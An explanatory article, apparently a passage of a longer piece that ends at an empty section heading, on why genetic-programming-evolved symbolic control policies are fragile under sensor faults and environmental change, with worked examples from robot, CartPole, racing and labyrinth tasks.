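# Fragility of evolved symbolic policies under sensor failure and environmental change

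## What an evolved symbolic policy is and what can go wrong with it

An evolved symbolic policy is a short, readable program that controls a machine or simulated agent and was produced by a search that imitates natural selection. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent senses, and sometimes what it remembers, to an action. Many learned policies are neural networks, whose behaviour is determined by thousands or millions of numerical weights. A symbolic policy consists of code, formulas, if-then rules or a small graph of operations, so a person can read it line by line.

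Take a small wheeled robot with one sensor, which measures the distance in metres to whatever stands in front of it. Its whole policy could be this:

```
if front < 0.5:
    turn
else:
    go forward
```

The reading `front` is the policy's only input, and 0.5 is a threshold. The rule runs in a loop in which it selects an action based on the reading, the motors carry out the action, and the robot's new position determines the next reading. A wrong reading can therefore affect later readings as well as the current action.

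### How evolution finds the program

Genetic programming is the usual method for finding such a rule without writing it by hand. *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023), which reports controllers evolved for a simulated four-legged robot, describes the general cycle. The search creates a population of random programs and runs each one on the task. It then selects the promising ones, combines and alters them, replaces some older programs with the results, and starts again.

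Selection needs a score, which the field calls fitness. For control tasks it is usually the average reward over a number of test runs, or episodes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, write it as

f(π) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)),

where π is the policy, K the number of episodes, sₜ the state at time step t, and R the reward for taking the action π(sₜ) in that state. The small robot might earn a point for every centimetre it drives and lose a hundred for a collision.

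*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves policies much like the robot's rule. Each policy is an ordered list of conditions that compare one input with a threshold, with a default action if no condition holds. The method starts with 200 random lists and runs each for five episodes. Fitness is the mean reward minus a penalty for every comparison in the list, so if two policies earn the same reward, the shorter one scores higher. The best quarter become parents. Crossover takes the first few rules from one parent and the rest from another. Mutation swaps the input in a comparison, flips "less than" to "greater than", moves a threshold, changes an action, or adds or deletes a rule. In the small robot's rule, one mutation could turn `front < 0.5` into `front < 0.3`, and another could replace `front` with a reading from the robot's left side, with the fitness of the resulting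 policy determining whether the change is kept.

On CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right, this search took five generations and less than four seconds to reach the maximum reward of 500. The winning policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. The rule does not use the other two inputs CartPole supplies, the cart's position and speed.

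Versions of the cycle differ mainly in how they select programs and how they vary them. In tournament selection, the search copies a few top programs unchanged, splits the others at random into small groups, and lets the best program in each group reproduce. Guo and colleagues use a large language model for the variation step. The model receives the parent programs and writes a modified or combined one. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also give the model images of how the parents behaved, so that its edits can address visible mistakes.

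### The forms a program can take

The oldest form is the expression tree, whose inner nodes are functions and whose leaves are inputs and constants. *Explainable Machine Learning Control* (2020) gives the example b·x + cos(y), which has addition at the top, multiplication and cosine below it, and b, x and y at the leaves. Such trees can serve directly as policies. Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, reproduces a policy by Mathurin Videau and colleagues for a simulated hopping robot, with one formula for each of its three joints. The formula for the first joint is sin(exp(s[8])), so that joint's command depends only on the input s[8].

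Linear genetic programming uses a list of instructions instead. Each instruction takes values from numbered storage places called registers, applies a function and stores the result in another register. Before the list runs, the system loads the sensor readings and constants into registers. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) points out that later instructions can easily reuse an intermediate result. One reading can therefore affect the action through several routes. If the registers keep their contents from one time step to the next, as in Kelly and colleagues' programs, the policy is stateful, meaning that past readings can influence the present action.

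Cartesian genetic programming arranges the operations as a graph. Each function node takes values only from the inputs or from earlier nodes, and output nodes at the end give the action. Some function nodes have no path to an output, and *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026) calls these inactive. A sensor that feeds only inactive nodes has no effect on the behaviour, even though it appears connected in the full graph.

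The robot's rule is a tiny decision tree with one condition and two leaves. A larger tree checks the readings against a series of conditions, from the root down to a leaf, which holds the action. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (2025) uses evolution to search for the conditions and Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, to choose the action in each leaf.

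A policy can also be a team of programs. Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, evolved teams for a simulated two-legged runner that meets five kinds of obstacle. Each program in a team computes a number, and the highest number determines whether control passes to another team or to a set of programs that compute the motor commands. In the best policy, the six programs that choose the behaviour use six of the runner's 19 inputs, and the choice depends mostly on the obstacle's identifying number and its distance. Separate programs drive the joints, so the whole policy may use more than six inputs.

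### Why people want readable policies

Researchers evolve symbolic policies mostly for safety and trust. In *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024) motivate their work with high-risk applications, where someone has to answer for what the controller does. Their register and graph programs were competitive with standard reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, and evolution tended to produce graphs small enough to explain. Wilson objects that existing tools for explaining neural networks show which information a network uses but not how it uses it.

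People can also edit readable code. Guo and colleagues evolved a 59-line program that landed a simulated spacecraft in 70% of attempts, against 60% for a neural network of about 10,000 parameters, though the network earned a higher average reward (214 against 144). An engineer who thinks the program brakes too late can find the line that fires the main engine when the descent is too fast and change the speed threshold. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) want game designers to be able to make similar edits, since designers often need to change one local rule and leave the rest alone. The paper does not use genetic programming, partly because it is prone to bloat, the build-up of dead and redundant code that makes a program hard to read.

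A short policy can also be hard to understand. Kelly and colleagues' policy for the four-legged robot fits in fewer than 40 lines. They traced how its sensor readings affect its actions, but could only conjecture what triggers its adaptation when a leg breaks, and left the full analysis to later work.

### Sensor faults

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) adopts the terms of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, which separates a fault from the error and failure it can cause. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. For the small robot, a loose wire is the fault, a reading of 2 metres in front of a nearby wall is the error, and the resulting collision is the failure.

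Possenti and colleagues classify faults as coming from hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. Fog counts as a fault in this broad sense, even though the sensor itself is sound. But a policy receives only the resulting number, so its behaviour depends more on the pattern of wrong numbers than on their origin. Most of the faults discussed below fit one of four patterns.

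| Fault | What reaches the rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | the true distance plus a random amount at each step | switches erratically between turning and driving near the threshold |
| Offset | the true distance plus a constant b | turns at 0.5 − b metres |
| Stuck value | the same number s at every step | turns forever if s is below 0.5, otherwise never turns |
| Dropout | no reading, or a null value | depends on how the code treats a missing value |

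Noise has little effect on the rule when the wall is far away. If the random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the chance of a false turn at any one step is below one in a million when the wall is a metre away and about 16% when it is 60 centimetres away. At 40 centimetres, the robot fails to turn in about 16% of steps, but it will probably still avoid the wall because it gets another reading a moment later.

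Averaging does not reduce the effect of an offset. Adding a constant b to the reading is equivalent to moving the threshold, so with b = 0.3 the robot turns only 20 centimetres from the wall, and with b = 0.5 it never turns. Real offsets can be intermittent, which *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) models by multiplying the constant by a random on-off variable and by a function that marks how long the fault lasts. Even a steady, moderate offset can disable a robot. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026), an offset of 0.3 radians per second in the gyroscope that measures turning stopped a four-legged robot from walking in all 16 episodes. That robot ran a learned black-box policy, so evolved programs are not the only ones vulnerable to offsets.

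*Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home sensors, defines a stuck fault as a reading that equals s from step τ to step τ + Δ and is correct outside that window. The length of the window matters as much as the value. If the small robot's sensor sticks at 2 metres for a tenth of a second as the robot nears a wall, the robot turns slightly late, but if the sensor sticks for several seconds, the robot drives into the wall. *Tureis* also lists drift, an error that grows slowly. For the small rule, this means an offset that starts out harmless and gets worse.

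Dropout is the hardest failure to define, because the same evolved rule can act differently depending on what value the surrounding code substitutes for a lost reading. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which tested driving programs in a racing simulator, let each defective sensor return either the correct reading or a null. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, represents a lost signal as zero. Zero from a wheel-speed sensor means standstill, but for the small robot it would mean that the wall is touching the sensor, and the robot would turn on the spot indefinitely. If the software substitutes the sensor's maximum range instead, the robot drives straight ahead. In many programming languages, the special value "not a number" makes the comparison `front < 0.5` false, which also sends the robot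 forward.

### Changes that leave the sensors working

An environmental change alters the task or its physics while the sensors still deliver correct readings. If someone waxes the floor, the small robot still measures 0.5 metres correctly, but it now slides further before it turns, so the threshold is too low. A broken motor is a separate kind of failure, in which the reading is correct and the rule selects the right action, but the machine fails to carry it out.

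Papers often group these problems together. Kelly and colleagues call all their changes environmental, but in their modified CartPole only the track, which tilts by up to 15 degrees, represents a change in the surroundings. The varying motor force represents effects such as a weak battery, and the varying friction represents worn joints. In their walking task, the motors of one leg stop producing force. None of these changes is a sensor fault, so success on these tasks is not direct evidence that a policy would cope with a wrong sensor reading.

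An environmental change can affect a policy in much the same way as a sensor fault. CartPole measures the pole's angle relative to the cart, so when the track tilts, the angle that balances the pole is no longer zero. A fixed rule then makes much the same error as it would if the sensor had a constant offset, even though the sensor works perfectly.

### Fault tolerance and fault recovery

Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025), in *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots*, distinguish two ways of coping with damage. Fault tolerance is the ability to maintain the desired behaviour despite the damage. In fault recovery, the robot or its controller changes after the damage, which restores the behaviour. The small robot would have some tolerance if it had two front sensors and a rule that turns if either reads below 0.5, because if one stuck at 2 metres, the other would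 still trigger the turn. It would show recovery if it detected a series of collisions and raised its threshold. Recovery usually involves a deeper initial drop in performance, since the robot performs badly until the change takes effect.

Baldini and colleagues studied how a robot recovers from sensor faults. A simulated robot with 24 proximity sensors had to drive around a square arena without collisions. Its controller was a random network of on-off switches, not an evolved program. The robot repeatedly tried new connections between its sensors and the network, and kept those that scored better. The researchers then disabled some or all of the 24 sensor connections by cutting them, freezing them at one value or feeding in random values. Performance fell at once in each case and then climbed back. Random values did the least damage in this task but the most when the robot had to drive towards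 a light, so there is no fixed ranking of faults by severity. The cause of the difference remains unclear. All the faults were between the sensors and the controller, so the robot's measure of its own performance stayed intact. A fault in the sensor itself could corrupt that measure too, and the robot might then adapt in the wrong direction.

Slowing one motor to half speed seemed to raise the score in the arena. The robot began to drive in a curve, which suited a circuit around a central block, and the scoring formula counted only whether each motor was on, not how fast it ran. A score can therefore hold up after damage more because of how the test is designed than because the policy is robust.

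### Readable and reliable

A policy is fragile if a small or partial change in its inputs or surroundings makes it perform much worse. In *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies*, Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024) list "solution fragility" among the known problems of graph-based genetic programming, although they also report graph policies that withstand sensor damage. The same concern applies to robot programs written by language models. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that no step in these programs checks the perception software's output, and that errors compound along the program.

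A reader can see from the CartPole rule that a dead position sensor would change none of its actions, and that a dead angle sensor could. But how soon the pole would fall if the angle read slightly too high depends on the cart, the pole and every later pass through the loop, so a reader cannot work it out from the rule alone. It takes experiments to find out whether a program that is easy to read is also safe to rely on when its inputs change.

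## Why evolution leaves a policy dependent on a few inputs

The CartPole rule that ignores two of its four inputs already earns the maximum reward of 500. Adding another comparison could not raise its score, and the penalty on length would lower it. Code that would help only if a sensor broke would lower the score for the same reason.

### The value of a backup rule

Suppose the small robot has a second front sensor, `spare`, and a mutation produces this rule:

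```
if front < 0.5 or spare < 0.5:
    turn
else:
    go forward
```

While both sensors work, the second comparison makes no difference. Let p be the fraction of episodes during evolution in which `front` fails, L the reward that the backup saves in each of those episodes, and c the cost of having it. The cost can be an explicit penalty on program size. It can also be search effort, because the search spends evaluations on finding and tuning the extra code that it could have spent on better driving. On average, the backup changes fitness by

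pL − c,

so selection favours it only if pL > c.

For example, if L = 100 and c = 1 (invented numbers), the backup breaks even when `front` fails in 1% of episodes and gains four points on average when it fails in 5%. If `front` never fails during evolution, p is zero and the backup loses one point however large L is, because a fault that never occurs can't affect the fitness score.

A search can also miss rare faults because it scores each program on a limited number of episodes. A fault with a rate of 1% is absent from all of 32 episodes with probability 0.99³² ≈ 0.72, so in about 72% of evaluations, a program with the backup scores one point less than the same program without it. If the fault occurs in one of the 32 episodes, the backup adds 100/32 ≈ 3.1 points to the average, and the program with the backup wins by 2.1. But tournament selection ignores the margin. If both programs face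 the same episodes, the one with the backup wins more than half of these contests only if the fault rate is above about 2.1%, roughly twice the break-even rate. With five episodes per evaluation, the number used to evolve the CartPole rule, the fault rate would have to be above about 13%.

A backup can disappear even when keeping it has no downside, because mutations can break it without lowering the score. Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, simulated this kind of loss in a biological trait. Each of 10,000 individuals had a gene network that switched fat production on in fat-poor surroundings and off in fat-rich ones. When the population lived permanently in fat-rich surroundings, the network decayed until its output was no better than chance. When variable surroundings returned every 100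 generations on average, accuracy dropped quickly at first but later recovered to more than 90%. When they returned every 1,000 generations, it recovered to more than 75%.

Occasional faults during evolution might therefore be enough to preserve a backup. But the simulated populations started with a working switch, and the recovery to 90% took about 100,000 generations. Searches for control programs often run for only a few hundred generations, so the initial drop is more relevant to them than the recovery.

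Evolution can favour robustness over speed when damage is frequent. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes experiments in Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. At high mutation rates, programs that copied themselves slowly but tolerated mutations tended to displace faster, more fragile ones. The mutations damaged the programs' own code, so the result supports the logic of the inequality but is not evidence about sensors.

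### Size limits, early luck and local optima

A backup may never appear even if its benefit would outweigh its penalty. Many searches set a maximum program size, and below that limit an extra comparison can carry no penalty. Once a program reaches the limit, a backup has to replace code that already contributes to reward, so the penalty for adding one rises sharply.

Chance in the first generations can also determine which inputs a population uses. Two sensors may be equally informative, but one random program may happen to use the first in a passable formula while the programs that read the second use it badly. Selection copies the passable program, and its descendants soon fill the population. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) counted the distinct program trees in each generation and found that the number fell notably in the first few generations, and more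 steeply when mutation was rare. An early loss of diversity often leads to premature convergence, in which the population settles on one kind of program too soon. This is only indirect evidence that populations lose inputs in this way, because the paper counted distinct trees and not the inputs they read.

Later mutations may be unable to correct an early choice. Suppose the robot's spare sensor reports centimetres instead of metres. If a mutation changes `front < 0.5` to `spare < 0.5`, the robot practically never turns. If a mutation changes it to `front < 50`, the robot always turns. Making both changes gives `spare < 50`, which is a good rule, but either change alone ruins the score, so the search discards it. The original rule is a local optimum, a program that no single small change improves.

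*Computational Complexity Analysis of Simple Genetic Programming On Two Problems* (2010) proves that a very simple search can stay stuck at a local optimum forever. The search keeps one program, makes one change at a time and accepts only changes that raise the score. In the problem called MAJORITY, a program is a collection of variables and their negations, and it scores a point for each variable that appears at least as often as its negation. If a negation outnumbers its variable by enough, no single change can score the point, so the search rejects the first of the several changes it needs. The probability of this does not shrink as the problem grows, and the expected running time is infinite. Ordinary genetic programming has a population and crossover, which offer more ways out, but local optima remain a practical concern, and researchers have studied them in policies for Atari games.

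Evolution can even leave out an input that the task requires. In *Generalization Performance of Vision Based Controllers for Mobile Robots*, Barate and Manzanera evolved programs that steered a simulated robot with a camera to a target across a room with three bookshelves. They scored each program on four runs with fixed starting points and targets. In one version, evolution built the whole program and could use the target's distance and direction. In the other, the researchers fixed the outline, so that the robot drove straight towards the target unless an evolved vision program detected an obstacle.

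The researchers then rearranged the room and retested the final populations. They picked one controller of each kind that did well in the new layout. The one with a free structure avoided obstacles but did not use the target's direction, and it reached the target in one of four runs, by chance. The one with the fixed outline reached it in three. Barate and Manzanera found that controllers with a free structure had difficulty balancing the two goals. They could run only about 40,000 evaluations, and the search space was full of local optima. The fixed outline partly reduced the difficulty by making every program use the target's direction.

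### Corridor-following vehicles

A program can score well by coincidence if its fitness test always runs the same way. Reynolds (1994), in *An Evolved, Vision-Based Behavioral Model of Obstacle Avoidance Behaviour*, evolved programs for a simulated vehicle that drove forward at constant speed and could avoid collisions only by steering. Each program determined how the vehicle's sensors were arranged and how their readings controlled the steering. Fitness was the number of simulation steps before the vehicle hit something.

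Without noise, the same program meets the same walls at the same distances and angles in every test, so it has to work only for the readings along one path. A formula that happens to produce a turn at the right moment scores as well as one that responds properly to the gap ahead. But a slightly different reading can put the vehicle on a path that the search never tested. Reynolds reported in a chapter of *Advances in Genetic Programming* that the controllers that evolved without noise were brittle.

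The chapter describes an attempt to solve this by adding noise to the fitness tests. A solution that depends on exact numbers should fail when the numbers vary, so noise should have much the same effect as a larger set of test runs. But the experiments did not produce a robust controller. Reynolds gives two reasons why noise makes evolution harder. It rules out brittle solutions, which are easier to evolve. It also makes scores unreliable, because the same program earns a different score each time. When this variation is about as large as the real differences between programs, selection often picks a lucky program over a better one, and progress slows markedly.

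Suppose, in the hypothetical backup-rule example, that a fault strikes 1% of episodes and lowers the score by 100 points. The average score of a program without the backup, taken over 32 episodes, then has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is larger than the one point the backup takes off the score. Halving that standard deviation would require four times as many episodes. Adding faults to the fitness test therefore makes a backup worth having, but the search also needs enough episodes to detect its benefit.

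To measure the distance to a wall, a program called a function named `look-for-obstacle` and gave it a direction. At first the direction could be the result of any calculation, so the vehicle could re-aim its sensors at every step. Reynolds (1994), in *The difficulty of roving eyes*, required the direction to be a constant. Evolution still chose where each sensor pointed, but the sensor then stayed fixed for the vehicle's lifetime. With this restriction, a population of 2,000 programs solved a corridor-following problem that populations of 10,000 had failed to solve. The scores of the random first-generation programs were distributed differently under the two sensor designs, which gave an early indication of which design would be easier.

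Reynolds's *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World* later reported success with noise as well. The range sensors and the steering were both noisy, and evolution determined the number and placement of the sensors. This time the noise discouraged brittle strategies and led to robust controllers. Noise had failed to do so earlier, so how programs could use their sensors probably mattered as much as the noise did. It is also easier for a program to tolerate noise than a dead sensor, because a noisy reading still carries most of its information and the program can cope without a backup.

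### Program teams in a labyrinth

Evolution can produce policies that ignore nearly all of a very large set of inputs. In *Emergent Braitenberg-style Behaviours for Navigating the ViZDoom 'My Way Home' Labyrinth*, Bayer, Smith and Heywood (2024) used tangled program graphs, the same kind of program team that controlled the two-legged runner, in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent starts at a random place in a labyrinth of rooms and corridors and has 2,100 steps to find a green vest. At each step it receives a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, or 19,200 inputs. The programs have no memory.

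The researchers evolved 120 teams for 1,000 generations and scored each on five episodes at a time. They then tested the winners from 100 random orientations in each of 17 rooms and corridors. Finding the vest earned one point, with a small deduction for every step. The average score was 0.561, lower than the median of 0.867, because the agents usually found the vest but sometimes failed completely. The programs that selected a behaviour read an average of 36 pixels each, and those that selected a movement read 28. A whole decision used at most 0.8% of the image, or about 150 pixels.

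The design of the search partly explains why the policies depend on few inputs. A team had two to four members. Each member had one program that competed for control, plus either a second program that chose the movement or a link to another team. A program had at most 128 instructions, each of which could read at most one pixel. The demands of the task matter too. Bayer and colleagues mention earlier teams that had to solve ten ViZDoom tasks at once, and the resulting solution read about 11,000 pixels. This fits the selection argument that a policy gains inputs when the fitness test rewards using them.

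The successful strategy was simple. The agent moved in a slow clockwise arc until it met a wall, followed the wall, and then began another arc. To see the strategy more clearly, the researchers put a winning agent in a large empty room with no vest. It had never encountered such a room during evolution, but it moved in the same way. They repeated the test with the colours and textures of each room in the labyrinth. The agent's behaviour changed significantly only with those of room 24, where it moved as if it had just arrived from the neighbouring corridor on its usual path.

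In the labyrinth, most journeys enter room 24 on that path. But an agent that starts in room 24 or the next corridor usually fails to find the vest, even though the corridor is close to the goal. The policy still raises average fitness because the gain on journeys from most of the labyrinth outweighs the losses from these two starting places. It therefore depends on how the agent usually enters a room as well as on a few pixels. The experiments changed the rooms but left the camera intact, so it remains unknown how many dead pixels the agent could tolerate.

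### Sheepdogs and lucky starting positions

A program can also depend on a favourable start. In *Evolving Shepherding Behavior with Genetic Programming Algorithms*, Brulé, Fung and colleagues (2016) evolved programs for a simulated dog that had to drive 20 sheep into a pen. Each program received four numbers, the coordinates of the dog and of the nearest free sheep. Fitness was the share of sheep in the pen after 500 steps. The dog and the sheep started at random positions within set areas.

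The first program to pen any sheep, called "split-dog", had evolved for only ten generations. It ran at the flock at full speed and split it. The simulated sheep attract one another, and from certain starting positions the flock came back together inside the pen while the dog was stuck in a corner. In one run, split-dog captured 15 of the 20 sheep this way. Over 10,000 runs, however, it did no better than a dog that moved at random, which captured about 5%.

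Random starts had not prevented this because of how programs were scored. Most programs in the first generations capture no sheep, so one that captures 15 in a single run and none in the other nine beats them with an average of 7.5%. Brulé and colleagues found that such fluctuations could mislead the search, and that averaging each score over ten runs only partly solved the problem.

Further evolution produced general solutions. After 220 generations, the best program for one dog captured 74% of the sheep, compared with 64% for the researchers' hand-written program. The best program for three dogs captured 78%. It remained reasonably effective with 5 or 100 sheep, and with sheep that moved faster, clustered less, or started in a different part of the field. Dependence on lucky starts can therefore be temporary if the fitness test varies the starts and the search runs long enough. The dogs'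 inputs were always accurate, so the experiment did not test sensor faults.

### When few inputs help

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) argue that using few inputs is a strength. A policy with many inputs can pick up spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold during training but have nothing to do with the task. If all the walls in the small robot's training rooms are white, a brightness sensor predicts walls as well as a distance sensor does. A policy that uses both readings may then fail in a building with grey walls, while one that reads only distance is unaffected.

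One example from Rajabpour and colleagues is a program that drives a car out of a tight parking space. It switches from moving forward to reversing when the distance to the car in front falls to 0.30 or less, and no other reading affects that switch. They also found that neural networks coped better with larger grid worlds when they received the sparse inputs that programs use. Most of the programs they discuss came from search methods other than genetic programming, and the tests changed the environment while the sensors kept working. The results therefore support sparse inputs as a protection against misleading surroundings, but not against sensor faults.

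The parking program uses only its front distance sensor to decide when to reverse. This protects the decision from irrelevant changes, but if the sensor sticks at a high value, the program never switches to reverse and the car keeps pressing forward. Using few inputs also doesn't guarantee that evolution chooses the right ones. If brightness and distance predict walls equally well in every training episode, policies using either one have the same fitness, and the search may settle on brightness alone.

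When sensors fail at random, a policy that reads only a few of them is usually unaffected but occasionally fails badly. For example, a racing program that reads two of its 29 sensors has a 93% chance of being unaffected when one sensor chosen at random fails. If we assume for simplicity that 100 points of reward depend equally on the sensors a policy reads, the racing program loses 50 points in two cases out of 29 and nothing in the rest, an average of about 3.4. A policy that reads all 29 sensors has the same average loss, but it loses about 3.4 points every time. A policy can do better on average only if it can replace a lost reading with another, and evolution without sensor faults does not select for that ability.

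A sparse policy is similarly safe from environmental changes that affect only the readings it ignores. It is vulnerable when a change alters the meaning of a reading it uses, as the tilted track does to the pole's angle, or makes an ignored reading important. For example, the CartPole rule could drive the cart off the end of a shortened track, because neither of its two inputs indicates where the track stops.

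## What happens inside a program when a sensor fails

A wrong reading affects a policy's action only if it changes the result of a comparison or calculation that the action depends on. The small robot's rule directly compares the sensor reading, which is the true distance plus an error, with 0.5.

### The chance of taking the wrong branch

Take any test of the form "x above θ", where θ is the threshold. Suppose the reading contains a random error e that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let the margin m be the distance between the true value and the threshold. If the true value lies above the threshold, the test gives the wrong answer only when e is below −m. Dividing by s converts e to a standard bell curve, so

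P(wrong branch) = P(e < −m) = P(e/s < −m/s) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The curve is symmetrical, so the formula also holds when the true value lies below the threshold.

With a margin of 0.2 and s = 0.1, the probability of taking the wrong branch is Φ(−2), or about 2.3% at each step. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong branch in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The small robot can usually correct a single mistake at the next step, and the probability of two wrong branches in a row in those 100 steps is only about 5%. Errors that change slowly are more dangerous for the robot because they make consecutive wrong branches more likely.

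An offset towards the threshold reduces the margin. With the same noise, an offset of 0.1 raises the probability of a wrong branch from 2.3% to 16%, and an offset of 0.3 raises it to 84%.

Calculations before the test can increase s, the standard deviation of the error. *Uncertain〈T〉* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) gives the example of a program that issues a speeding ticket if a car exceeds 60 mph. It calculates speed from two GPS positions, each accurate to within 4 metres 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, they combine to √2 × 4 ≈ 5.7 metres. For positions taken a second apart, the speed is therefore accurate only to within 12.7 mph, and s is about 6.5 mph. A car travelling at 57 mph has a margin of 3 mph, so its chance of getting an undeserved ticket is Φ(−3/6.5), which matches the 32% the paper reports. In the paper's recording of a walk, the same kind of calculation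 gave a speed of 59 mph at one point.

A margin can also be zero. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. Bornholt and colleagues added noise to each cell's readings of its neighbours. A live cell with exactly two live neighbours is on the threshold, so even slight noise gives it a 50% chance of dying. About 8% of decisions were wrong, whether the noise was weak or strong. Another version made no mistakes at the same noise levels. It rounded each reading to 0 or 1 before adding the readings up, which gave each one a margin of half a unit, and it could sample a sensor several times before deciding.

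People wrote these programs by hand, but evolution can also leave small margins. If sensor readings are exact during evolution, every threshold that separates the two cases earns the same fitness, so selection does not favor one in the middle of the gap.

In some tasks the margin is small almost all the time. The evolved CartPole rule switches at an angle of −0.02, and a balanced pole stays close to zero. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which replaces a neural network with a decision tree, notes that under a threshold-based controller the pole swings back and forth within limits instead of staying perfectly at zero. It also measures how often the force changes sign, which engineers call chattering. When the pole is almost upright, noise can easily cause a push in the wrong direction, but one such push does little harm. A wrong branch matters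 much more when the two branches lead to very different results.

### A racing program with two inputs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* contains a program whose two branches are nearly identical. It controls the accelerator of a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, and reads only two of 29 sensors. `TrackPos` is the car's position across the track, and `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program did not come from evolution. The researchers first trained a neural network to drive, then used it to guide a search for a program that behaved similarly. In plain notation, the program is:

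```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

accelerator = 3.97 * (target - RPM)
            + 0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last 5 readings)
            + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

The first term responds to the gap between the target and the engine speed, the second to the recent total of that gap, and the third to the change since the previous reading. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative.

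*Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), a manual for the simulator's competition software, defines `TrackPos` as 0 on the centre line, −1 at the right edge of the track and +1 at the left edge. If the software reads a missing value as zero, the program can't distinguish the fault from a correct reading for a car in the middle of the track. By contrast, one group of distance sensors typically returns −1 when it has no reliable value, which a program can recognise as a fault because a real distance can't be negative.

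If the car is off centre when `TrackPos` fails, the target rises from 0.40 to 0.44. This raises the output by 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or about 0.16. The third term does not use the target, so it stays the same. The test is extremely sensitive to noise, since on a track 10 metres wide the central band extends only 5 millimetres to each side of the centre line. But the program has only two targets, so a wrong value of `TrackPos` moves the accelerator by at most a sixth of its range.

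`RPM` does not appear in the `if`, but losing it has a much larger effect. The table shows a car on the centre line whose engine runs at 0.44 and whose `RPM` reading disappears for two steps. The example keeps the true engine speed constant for simplicity.

| Step | RPM reading | First term | Second term | Third term | Output | Accelerator after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last correct reading | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
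| First missing reading | 0 | 1.75 | 0.004 | 21.47 | 23.22 | 1 |
| Second missing reading | 0 | 1.75 | 0.009 | 0 | 1.76 | 1 |
| Sensor recovers | 0.44 | 0 | 0.009 | −21.47 | −21.46 | 0 |

The last column differs from the output because the accelerator accepts only values from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), and the simulator clips anything outside that range to the nearest limit. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* proves that the output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal readings, but notes that clipping makes this guarantee of little use in TORCS.

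Clipping reduces outputs of 23.22 and 1.76 to the same command, full throttle. The jump of 21 lasts one control step, so it produces about 20 milliseconds of full throttle. If the reading stays missing, the first term alone keeps the throttle fully open. The third term does more damage when a loose connection makes the reading come and go, because the throttle then opens fully each time the reading is lost and closes each time it returns.

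Clipping does not protect the car from small errors. If the reading drops by only 0.02, the third term adds 0.98 to the output, almost the accelerator's full range. As with the GPS speeds, subtracting one noisy reading from another amplifies the noise. An `RPM` error of 0.003 moves the output as far as the `if` ever can, although a person checking this program for weak points might start with the `if`.

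The jump also depends on what replaces the missing value. If the software repeated the last correct reading instead, `RPM` would stay at 0.44 and the third term would be zero. The program would keep responding to an old engine speed, which would do little harm for a few steps but could do more as the real speed changed.

A failure of `TrackPos` is more serious for the car than the accelerator program suggests. The same search produced a steering program that reads only `TrackPos`:

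```
steering = 0.97 * (0 - TrackPos)
         + 0.05 * (sum of 0 - TrackPos over the last 5 readings)
         + 49.98 * (previous TrackPos - TrackPos)
```

Suppose the car is at 0.3, left of the centre line, when the reading drops to zero. The drop looks like a sudden move to the right, so the third term jumps to about 15. After the output is clipped, the car steers fully left for one step, towards the nearer edge. If the reading stays missing, the output soon falls to zero and the car drives straight, even at a bend. When the researchers made both sensors cut out at random, the car crashed sooner at the higher dropout rate.

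### Faults that outlast the bad reading

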